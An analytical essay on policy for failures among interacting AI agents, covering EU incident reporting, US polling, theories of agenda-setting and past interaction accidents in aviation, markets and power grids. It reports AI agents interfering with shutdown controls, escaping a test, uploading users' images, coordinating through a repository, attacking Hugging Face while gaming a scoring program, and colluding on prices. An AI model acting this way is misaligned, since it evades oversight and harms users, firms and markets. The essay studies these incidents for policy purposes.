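The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. Four months later, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the draft for assuming that each incident is caused by one system on one occasion. They wanted the guidance to recognise explicitly that harm can come from interactions between systems and can build up over many events.

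One example of harm that builds up is a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks, which Claude carried out without the context that would have revealed their purpose. Together the tasks amounted to an attack on critical industries, but no single task would clearly have been reportable.

The draft partly addresses the first criticism, because an indirect causal link is enough to trigger a report. If a retailer's agent acts on bad data from a supplier's agent and somebody is seriously hurt, the providers of both agents might have to report. But each would describe its own system, possibly to authorities in different countries, and neither would have to identify the other agent. Officials might therefore not realise that the two reports are about the same accident.

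The Commission had planned to finish the guidance in time for August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. It does not appear to have adopted a final version by early October, so the criticism seems to remain unanswered. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives it more time to respond. Freshfields notes that the draft applies only to Article 73, so the guidance would not change the duty on general-purpose models.

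The Omnibus may help more than the guidance. It makes the AI Office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and directs serious-incident reports on those systems to the Office. The Office will therefore receive reports on many of the largest developers' models and products, and could look for connections among them. Reports on systems that other companies build on those models generally go to national authorities, so the Office will not see them.

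### Databases and voluntary reports

Voluntary collections can include cases below the legal reporting thresholds. According to ITWeb, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted databases, cyber intrusions and interference with shutdown controls. OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. A database may count 53 similar uploads as one incident, so a raw total is a poor measure of how often agents fail.

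The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a common reporting framework meant to make records from different countries compatible. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes it as supporting both mandatory and voluntary reports. A common format would help with failures between agents only if it had a place to list every agent involved. Otherwise two firms could each fill in the form correctly without recording that their reports are connected.

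Companies also exchange information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell one another about security weaknesses, threats to their models and dangerous new abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that the details of how members use the agreement are unclear. A developer could learn about a dangerous pattern this way, but the public and most firms that use agents would not.

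The same institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI in November 2025. The company published one ten months later, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, less than two weeks after the wiki became public. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then investigate, and the company decides whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the timetable:

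| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | No fixed date |

The first two targets are ambitious compared with the months that most cases took in 2026. But OpenAI has said the Hugging Face attack would have gone into the third group (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). That group is for complex cases, especially those involving outsiders, so failures between different companies' agents would probably go there too.

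OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Two concern agents that shared information, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. One is the file-sharing case in April, and in the other, models used a software repository as a message board. OpenAI warns that the reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many agents the company ran, how thoroughly it searched, and how many cases it decided not to publish.

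### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders revealed both the wiki and the RubyGems cases, so a system that accepts reports only from developers would have depended on OpenAI to report them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues complain that the draft guidance on Article 73 offers no organised route for users, researchers, campaign groups or whistleblowers to submit reports. The AI Office launched a whistleblower tool in late 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches* (2025), but it is for breaches of the Act, so it is poorly suited to a failure in which every company followed the rules.

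Matias and Zhang want independent reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. They note that many agents run on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model usually cannot see what users do with it and so cannot report their accidents. The RAISE Act also shares a weakness with the EU's duties on advanced models, because it identifies frontier models by the money and computing power spent on training. Matias and Zhang would take account of an agent's tools, its independence and where it operates.

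Outside reports also have weaknesses. The researchers who examined RubyGems could see what agents did on the registry, but OpenAI held the records that might confirm or refute their account. A rival could also submit misleading reports. Matias and Zhang recommend strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest, along with infrastructure that makes reporting easier.

### The case against wider duties

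A low reporting threshold could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. BSA (2025), a trade group for software companies, argues that firms should report only serious harm, such as harm to people's health or safety, and that AI rules should fit with existing laws. Fitting the rules to existing laws is reasonable, since a single computer break-in can already trigger reports under data-protection and cybersecurity law.

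Regulators also have limited staff to read reports. The EU unit that enforces the rules on advanced models had 36 people in August 2026, according to TNW. If nine of them read incident reports full-time, and each report took one person a day, they could handle about 2,000 a year. If each agent's conduct counted as a separate incident, the 3,103 agents on the wiki would produce more reports than those nine could read in a year.

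Grouping similar incidents solves much of this problem. The code of practice already lets developers combine them in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest, so the wiki would need only one report. Arnold and Llerena also suggest accepting periodic reports for less urgent events and letting companies combine and anonymise their data. Periodic reports would be too slow for an attack in progress, but they would suit most failures, which are not emergencies.

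Security is a harder objection to answer. A detailed account of how agents escaped a test could teach attackers to do the same, and a government archive of such accounts would be an attractive target. Keeping reports confidential reduces the first danger, and delaying publication limits it further. But secrecy can leave other companies unaware of a weakness they may share, and it prevents public discussion, which allowed outside experts to raise useful questions about the Hugging Face attack. A regulator could warn the firms at risk quickly and publish the technical details after they have fixed the problem.

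Reporting also takes time from the engineers who are trying to contain a failure. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice first and a fuller account after resolving the incident. They also warn that if a duty applies only to problems a company finds in its own risk assessments, the company can avoid reports by assessing less, so the law has to set a minimum standard for the assessments. Purely voluntary disclosure also discourages reporting, because companies that reveal more attract more scrutiny.

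These replies support a broad duty to send short notices and a much narrower duty to provide detailed reports. This system would work for failures between agents only if someone compared the notices. One firm might report an unexplained surge in requests, and another might report an agent that kept retrying a task. Each notice would look trivial alone, and Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws limit what agencies can share about companies' internal use of AI.

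## What the public wants and how far it moves politicians

Even after a failure becomes public, most politicians won't spend time on it until it matters to voters. In 2026 polls, large majorities of Americans wanted stricter rules for AI, but few said it was the issue they cared about most. Salience, or how much an issue matters to people, is different from opinion, which is what they answer when a pollster asks. Salience shows in what people raise unprompted and how they vote.

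Strong public support for regulating AI can put little pressure on politicians. In a poll that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation of AI, Reuters reported. In an NBC News poll the same month, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). If hardly anyone chooses a candidate because of AI, a politician can oppose a popular AI rule and lose very few votes.

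### Large majorities want stricter rules

In September, 73% of American adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*). A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% did not trust the leaders of those companies (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders describe similar worries in an AP-NORC poll (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

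| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Margin of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | 3 points | 55% said slowing AI development would be good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 adults | 3.5 points | 91% called guardrails for AI very or somewhat important |
| AP-NORC | 24 to 28 September | 2,140 adults | 2.9 points | 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly |
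| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 5 October | 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters | 2 points | 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future |

A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll also found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).

The wording of a question affects how much these results show. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% wanted guardrails and 69% agreed it was important to stay ahead of China. Many people must have said yes to both, because they didn't have to choose. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll did make people choose, and 73% put safe and responsible development first, while 23% chose staying ahead of other countries. That is better evidence of what people would give up, although few of them would directly notice slower AI development.

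Quinnipiac also asked which kind of candidate people would prefer. Its analyst Tim Malloy described the options as someone who wants guardrails and would "slow it down a bit", or someone who is "more go, go, go". Nearly three-quarters preferred the cautious candidate, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Malloy was paraphrasing, and the questionnaire was presumably more neutral. But far fewer than three-quarters would change their vote over AI, because real candidates also differ on party, prices and much else.

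### Few voters put AI first

Public concern about AI looks weaker in polls that compare it with other issues. In October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. Supporters of Democratic candidates were more likely to call it very important (54%) than supporters of Republican candidates (34%).

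*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Half of them also said AI was moving too fast. The poll was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had run unsuccessfully for Congress and been a leading target of the AI industry. His group had no obvious reason to want AI to rank last, which makes that result more credible.

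About four in ten voters wanted the next Congress to make new AI laws a high priority, compared with 80% for lowering the cost of living and 68% for ending the war with Iran, according to the Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. AP-NORC interviewed 1,119 adults for the poll between 8 and 12 October, with a margin of error of 3.9 points (Outlook India, *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities*).

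The figures range from 3% to 44% partly because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who must name one top issue will usually name prices or democracy. The same voter can rate a dozen issues as very important if asked about each one separately. Neither method is ideal for predicting votes, since an issue can matter a lot to a voter without coming first.

Even 3% of voters can matter in a close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and 3% of them, or 9,000, care most about data centres. If a third of those switch from one candidate to the other, one side loses 3,000 votes and the other gains 3,000, so the margin changes by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points. That gives candidates good reason to listen to these voters, but the voters probably want a limit on data centres rather than action on failures between AI agents.

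### Opinion before and after the Hugging Face attack

If the attack of July 2026 was a warning shot, more people should have become worried about AI afterwards. Pollsters repeated several questions, which makes a rough comparison possible:

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change | Does the attack fall in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future (Reuters/Ipsos, voters) | About 62%, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 | About 0 | Yes |
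| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | No, both came after it |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | +8 | Yes |
| Would oppose a data centre in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 | +7 | Yes |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 49%, February to March 2026 | 61%, June to July 2026 | +12 | Mostly no, since interviews ended on 19 July |

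The share of voters who fear that AI could get out of control hardly changed, although that fear is the one closest to what happened in July. A large and lasting change in the number of worried voters is therefore unlikely, but there could have been a smaller change, or a jump in July that had faded by October. The comparison also doesn't measure how worried voters are. A voter who already feared losing control of AI in 2025 would give the same answer in 2026 even if she had become much more worried.

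The fear also predates AI agents. In May 2023, 61% of Americans already believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The question was slightly different, but the result suggests that most people who can be frightened by this idea had heard it years before the attack. Support for regulation was already high in August 2025, when 68% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025).

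The rise from 36% to 39% is weak evidence that opinion changed. If the August poll had the same three-point margin of error as September's, the margin for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. OpenAI had also admitted its part in the attack on 21 July, so the August poll already included any immediate reaction.

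If public opinion did move in September, warnings from the people who build AI may have affected it more than anything the agents did. The wiki episode became public early that month, but a researcher also publicly left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and leading companies called for a slowdown. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed the news of those calls.

The eight-point rise in opposition to AI choosing military targets is too large to be sampling error alone. But the two polls were more than a year apart, and the United States was at war with Iran by the second, so people may well have been reacting to the war.

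The most careful comparison is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on interviews with the same 1,241 people in both waves. This removes much of the noise that comes from drawing a new sample each time. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 17). The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI to affect the country negatively fell from 42% to 39%, but neither of the last two changes was statistically significant.

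Annenberg's interviews ended two days before OpenAI admitted its role, so the largest shift in American opinion about AI in these polls happened before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone. That shift also makes Quinnipiac's seven-point rise weaker evidence that the attack changed opinion, because people were already turning against data centres.

A survey experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either a short account of an accident with AI agents or an unrelated story, then ask everyone the same questions. A third group could read a version of the accident with a single agent at fault, which would show whether interaction between agents worries people more. If support is around 60%, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. The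 three groups would total about 4,500 people, the size of the October Reuters/Ipsos poll. No such experiment on the July attack appears to have been published, and even a good one would measure only the effect of reading one story, and that effect may disappear within weeks.

### What people have in mind when they ask for rules

None of the published results from these polls separates failures between agents from AI in general. The nearest is a question in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share of Americans who saw a high risk of each of these outcomes:

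- AI hacking secure computer systems, 73%
- the loss of many jobs, 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 62%
- greater economic inequality, 54%
- human extinction, 33%

The hacking result is consistent with the July attack, but respondents could equally have been thinking of a criminal using a chatbot to write malware. Brian O'Neill of Quinnipiac University said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A rule against misuse would do little about harm that agents cause while each one follows its owner's wishes.

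Jobs are clearly a large part of the demand. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. In June, 53% of respondents feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

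Public concern about AI extends beyond jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In Annenberg's summer interviews, 69% of people expected AI to harm privacy and data security, compared with 58% who expected it to harm employment.

Unlike these fears, a data centre is something people can oppose in a particular place. In the Quinnipiac poll, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans would oppose one in their community. Malloy cites noise, energy use and the environment as the reasons. Concern about AI's effect on the environment had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

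Opposition to data centres could just reflect a general dislike of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. But Annenberg's results count against this explanation, since opposition to data centres rose sharply while expectations of AI stayed about the same. Dislike of AI is probably part of the cause, because it makes people readier to object to noise and higher electricity bills when a company proposes a data centre.

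### What the word "swarm" conveyed

Most people know the July attack through the press, since few will read an investigators' report on 1,200 agents. Several journalists used the word "swarm". A Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal attributes the attack to "a swarm of OpenAI AI agents", and *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) uses the term for agents that work together outside their instructions.

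The word makes clear that many agents acted together, which "rogue AI" does not. A reader who understands this can see why testing one agent alone might miss the danger.

However, it also suggests that the agents acted as one creature with one purpose, while Wijk and colleagues found several organisers and some agents that stayed out of the attack. Wright counts every agent on the message board as an attacker. Wright also says the agents hid their tracks from human researchers, when they were apparently trying to fool the scoring program. These details make the attack look like a conspiracy against people and draw attention away from the OpenAI staff who let the test continue.

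"Swarm" is an even worse description of quieter failures. Nobody would call two booksellers' pricing programs a swarm, or petrol stations whose prices gradually rise together. If politicians think of failures between agents as swarms, they may write rules against large groups of agents that attack computers and leave out two agents that cause harm without breaking any rule.

No pollster seems to have tested how the word affects opinion. The word doesn't seem to have changed much about how officials frame the problem. When Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, responded to these concerns, he described what was new as "the ability of these models". Most AI rules already use this language of capability.

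### How attention becomes policy

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events to help explain why some public worries lead to laws and others do not. He defined these as sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. They affect a particular place or group, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. A focusing event gives organised groups that want change new evidence and new supporters, but it does not produce a law by itself, and groups that benefit from the existing rules try to play it down.

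The Hugging Face attack fits this definition of a focusing event fairly well, because it was sudden and became public within days. The wiki episode fits badly, since it lasted weeks and became public long after it ended. Price collusion hardly fits at all. Even a good focusing event needs somebody to use it, and the July attack left no large group of victims who could organise.

John Kingdon put more weight on timing. In his account, problems, proposals and political conditions develop mostly separately. People notice problems through accidents and statistics, specialists work on proposals for years, and politics changes with elections and the public mood. A law becomes likely in the short periods when all three come together, usually because a determined person connects them. If no proposal is ready when an accident happens, the accident may not lead to a law.

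In the autumn of 2026 the problem was visible and the politics were fairly favourable to action. An election was coming, and about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, so either party could still have won voters over. The weak point was the proposals for dealing with failures between agents. Srinivasan's proposal to record every handoff is fairly concrete, but it depends on reliable identities for agents, which do not yet exist. A ban on new data centres, by contrast, needs no new technology, and a town can adopt one by itself.

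Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public attention to a problem rises and fades. Experts worry about the problem before the public notices it, and then an alarming event brings a burst of enthusiasm for solving it. People gradually realise what a solution would require, including from them. Many become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes its place. Agencies and programmes that governments create during the enthusiastic phase often survive, so a short period of attention can have lasting results if somebody uses it.

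Downs thought public attention was most likely to fade when a problem harms only a minority, when the arrangements that cause it benefit many others, and when it stops being exciting. Failures between agents seem to meet all three conditions. Most people have never knowingly suffered from one, many benefit from cheap automated services, and a second or third hacking incident is less newsworthy than the first. Data centres should hold attention longer because people who live nearby hear the noise every day.

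For someone who wants rules on how agents interact, Birkland's account suggests organising the people an accident harms, Kingdon's suggests having a proposal ready in advance, and Downs's suggests getting an institution created before the public loses interest. These are compatible, but I think the proposal matters most, because in 2026 there was already plenty of public support but no simple proposal for people to back.

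### Data centres in the midterm elections

The 3 November elections tested how much concern about AI affects votes. Local ballots included 41 measures on data centres, mostly bans, temporary halts and zoning restrictions. Opponents of data centres won all but two, according to Reason. Over half of voters told CBS News that data centres were a major factor in their vote.

Evidence also suggests that the issue did little to decide who won. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). CBS News (2026) attributed the Democrats' victory to economic frustration and a rejection of President Trump's policies, without mentioning AI. Campaign staff in both parties had told the *New York Post* that messages against data centres were performing poorly, and Democrats who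 featured the issue in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not.

Reason argues that advertising about data centres brought little benefit because nearly every candidate had turned against them, so the issue no longer distinguished one candidate from another. That is plausible, since 61% of voters in the Pew survey disliked leaders who support building data centres nearby and only 8% liked them, so few candidates had anything to gain by defending data centres. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult districts were more willing to try an unusual message and would have done badly anyway. But Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas made data centres central to their campaigns and won.

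Climate Power, an advocacy group, claims a larger effect. Its exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group has an interest in this conclusion, and an advantage on an issue doesn't show how many votes the issue won. Many of those voters would have chosen a Democrat because of prices alone.

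If Reason's explanation is right, public anger can change what candidates promise without changing who wins. But that anger was about an issue that directly affected people's neighbourhoods, and none of the evidence from November shows voters rewarding or punishing anyone over AI agents.

Political groups with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had also put more than $55 million into the 2026 races by October, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, roughly three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received such money. However, an advocacy group for AI regulation co-sponsored the poll, and few voters know who funds their candidates. On a subject as technical as agents' records, a company that follows a bill closely will usually have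 more influence than a majority of voters who don't know the bill exists.

### Whether broad demand helps

Broad public demand for AI regulation could still lead to rules on failures between agents, because it makes any AI law easier to pass. A legislator who would never write a bill about messages between agents can add a clause on them to a larger bill that voters want. In the Quinnipiac poll, a large majority favoured making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. If such a law passed, regulators could include tests of several agents together without the public needing to understand why. Wider duties to report accidents could likewise cover failures between agents.

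The same demand could also divert legislators from failures between agents. Their time is limited, and 56% of voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll backed limits on building data centres. A legislator who votes for such limits can truthfully tell voters that she acted on AI. The limits might slow growth in the number of agents by making computing power scarcer, but a company could run the same agents from another state, and they would fail in the same ways. Laws on jobs or criminal misuse could likewise satisfy many worried voters without addressing these failures.

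The helpful effect seems more likely for general duties, such as keeping records or reporting accidents, which cover agents among other things. Interaction-level measures are more likely to lose out, because they need technical preparation and few voters will notice if a bill omits them. Of the public demands in these polls, keeping AI under human control comes closest to covering such measures. But a government could claim to have met that demand by requiring an off switch for every model, which would be of limited use in an accident where nobody can tell which of five companies' agents to switch off.

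## What earlier accidents in interacting systems led to

Before companies had AI agents, interactions between separate automatic systems had harmed people in aviation, stock markets, power grids and petrol sales. Regulators responded to some of these failures within weeks and to others only after a decade. They responded faster when a remedy was ready and one body had authority over the whole system, and these factors mattered more than the size of the loss.

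### Two crews with conflicting orders

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance device that works independently of air traffic control. It obtains the altitude of nearby aircraft by radio and calculates when they will be closest. At cruising height, it alerts the pilots 48 seconds before that moment. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it orders them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the device, the two devices coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. In the early 2000s, controllers on the ground could not see these orders.

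On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights, which carried 677 people between them, and told the wrong one to descend. Its captain obeyed, although his collision-avoidance device displayed an instruction to climb. The other crew followed their own device's instruction to descend, so both aircraft were descending. Last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people in one cabin, nine of them seriously, according to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission.

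Seventeen months later, on 1 July 2002, the same conflict killed 71 people above Überlingen in southern Germany. Germany's accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

- **21:34:42:** The devices in a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo aircraft alert both crews.
- **21:34:49:** The Swiss controller tells the Tupolev to descend.
- **21:34:56:** The devices order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both crews descend.
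- **21:35:03:** The controller, who has had no reply, repeats his order to the Tupolev.
- **21:35:19:** The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller is dealing with a third aircraft and misses the message.
- **21:35:32:** The aircraft collide.

The BFU found that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if the devices had not reacted. The devices would very probably have prevented it if both crews had obeyed them. Together, the order and the devices sent both aircraft down. The devices can reverse their orders, but only after the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both crews were descending at almost the same rate, so the aircraft never got that far apart.

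The Überlingen collision was only partly an interaction failure. The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through to him.

The investigators had unusually good evidence. The impact and fire destroyed the Boeing's device, but the investigators recovered some of the data they needed from the Tupolev's memory chip, because each device stores data about the other aircraft.

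### What Japan asked for, and when

The dated documents give little support to the common account that Japan asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation rules, to act after the near miss, and that ICAO did nothing until people died. Japan's investigators published an interim report in June 2001 with three recommendations, all for their own government. They wanted it to review communication between pilots and controllers, improve controllers' training and study how pilots react to the warnings, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001).

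The Japanese investigators' final report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision. It recommended that ICAO state explicitly that pilots must follow the collision-avoidance device and that manoeuvring against its instructions is dangerous. Fullbrook (2002) reported after the collision that the investigators were about to urge ICAO officials in Montreal to do this. Japan may have raised the matter informally before then, but ICAO traces its own review to the July report.

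ICAO responded quickly with a letter to governments, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), which asked for urgent action on 30 August 2002. The letter quoted training guidance that ICAO had sent out in 1997, which already advised pilots to follow their collision-avoidance device if a controller's order conflicted with it. But ICAO's main operating procedures still left the choice to the pilot's "best judgement and full authority".

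Manufacturers and airlines had based their manuals on these inconsistent rules. FlightGlobal reported that both Überlingen crews had followed their own countries' procedures. According to the BFU, however, the Tupolev's manual was less clear. It forbade manoeuvres against the collision-avoidance device's instructions but also described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision.

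ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003 to require crews to comply immediately with collision-avoidance alerts, even against a controller's order, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). That was about 17 months after the collision and 34 months after the near miss. If ICAO had acted as quickly after the near miss, the rule would have taken effect at the end of June 2002, within days of the collision, but the Tupolev's crew might not have trained on it yet.

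Most of the delay after the near miss came from the investigation, which took more than 17 months. It is hard to know how much sooner ICAO acted because of the deaths at Überlingen. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) presents the changes mainly as a response to the Japanese findings, so the near miss might have led to the same rule without a collision. But ICAO sent the letter while investigators in Germany were still investigating a crash with the same cause, and officials could hardly have ignored it.

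Fullbrook reports that Japan Airlines had changed its own procedure after the near miss. The change protected the airline's passengers, but it did not apply to a Russian crew. Only a common rule could ensure that both crews in an encounter responded in the same way.

The new rule changed how the parts of the system interacted, and it worked in at least some later cases. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes two airliners whose devices gave orders that conflicted with the controller's (EUROCONTROL, 2007). Both crews followed the devices, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet apart vertically. Technical repairs took longer. In 2003 ICAO was still planning to study whether the devices could send their orders to controllers automatically. The European Union did not require existing airliners to carry software with better logic for reversing those orders until December 2015.

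### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on 30 September. They traced the fall to a mutual fund company that was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

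The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Many early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding large positions. They soon began selling the contracts to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

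This trading looked like demand. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although nobody new wants to buy. The fund had chosen a rule that would normally keep its sales small relative to the market, but the other traders' programs caused it to sell faster.

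The futures exchange's safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. In the share market, some trades went through at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades because they were priced at least 60% away from earlier values.

On 10 June, five weeks after the crash and 16 weeks before the regulators published their report, the SEC approved new trading pauses for individual shares. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes. Exchanges already had the power and the equipment to do this.

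Better trading records took about ten years. The SEC proposed a single audit trail of orders across all US share markets in May 2010, adopted a rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. Brokers began reporting to it in June 2020. An exchange can pause trading on its own, but an audit trail needs thousands of firms to record orders in the same form, and the industry disputed its cost and the security of its data.

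The causes remain in dispute. The futures exchange denied that the fund's sales had set off the fall. Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) later found that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern as prices fell, which makes it harder to blame them for unusual conduct that day. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, an individual trader near London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. The official report had not mentioned him, and economists disagree about how much his orders mattered. The trading pauses did not depend on any of these explanations, so regulators did not need to withdraw them when the explanations changed.

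### How a blackout made voluntary rules binding

About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power on 14 August 2003. A joint task force of the two governments concluded in its final report, published in April 2004, that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had failed without the operators noticing. Three high-voltage lines then touched overgrown trees and shut off within about 40 minutes. Each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, and shortly after 4 p.m. the failure spread across the region in a few minutes.

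Protective switches helped to spread the blackout. A switch disconnects a line that seems to be in danger, which protects the equipment but shifts its current to other lines. Suppose three lines can each carry 100 units and are each carrying 70. If one disconnects, the other two must carry 105 each, so their switches disconnect them as well. The whole district then loses power, even though every switch has protected its own line.

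Estimates of the blackout's cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. Epidemiologists later estimated that it caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Its financial cost made it a limited catastrophe, although its death toll fell just short of the "severe" band on the experts' scale.

Electricity companies had founded a reliability council in 1968, after an earlier blackout, but its standards were voluntary. Two large blackouts in the western United States in 1996 led an advisory panel to recommend binding standards in 1998. Congress considered bills to create them but passed none. The 2003 task force repeated the recommendation and put it first on its list. Congress made it law in August 2005, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

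The specific proposal had wide support by late 2003, but it was part of a large energy bill that the Senate blocked that November, largely over whether makers of a petrol additive should be immune from lawsuits. An unrelated dispute can therefore delay a clause in a larger bill for years.

FirstEnergy's neglect of its trees and software was an obvious cause of the blackout, and some of the task force's findings concerned that company. But the task force recommended rules for every company on the shared grid, since any of them could start the next cascade. The reliability council was ready to write and enforce those rules because it had been doing much of that work for 35 years.

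### When prices rise without an accident

Pricing programs can do harm for years without producing an event that anyone can investigate. In the best-known laboratory study, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulation. The programs could see past prices but could not send messages. The researchers measured collusion by how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the level that a monopoly would earn:

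Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the firms earn as much as a monopoly. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both gradually returned to high prices. A program that undercuts its rival gains little if the rival soon retaliates, so prices stay high without an agreement.

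These programs learned slowly, but that is only weak reassurance. They needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle into a pattern, which would take more than 2,300 years at one price a day. However, real sellers can train programs in simulations first, and language models have already been trained on text about price wars. In Anthropic's experiments, agents with a private channel were agreeing on minimum prices by the third round.

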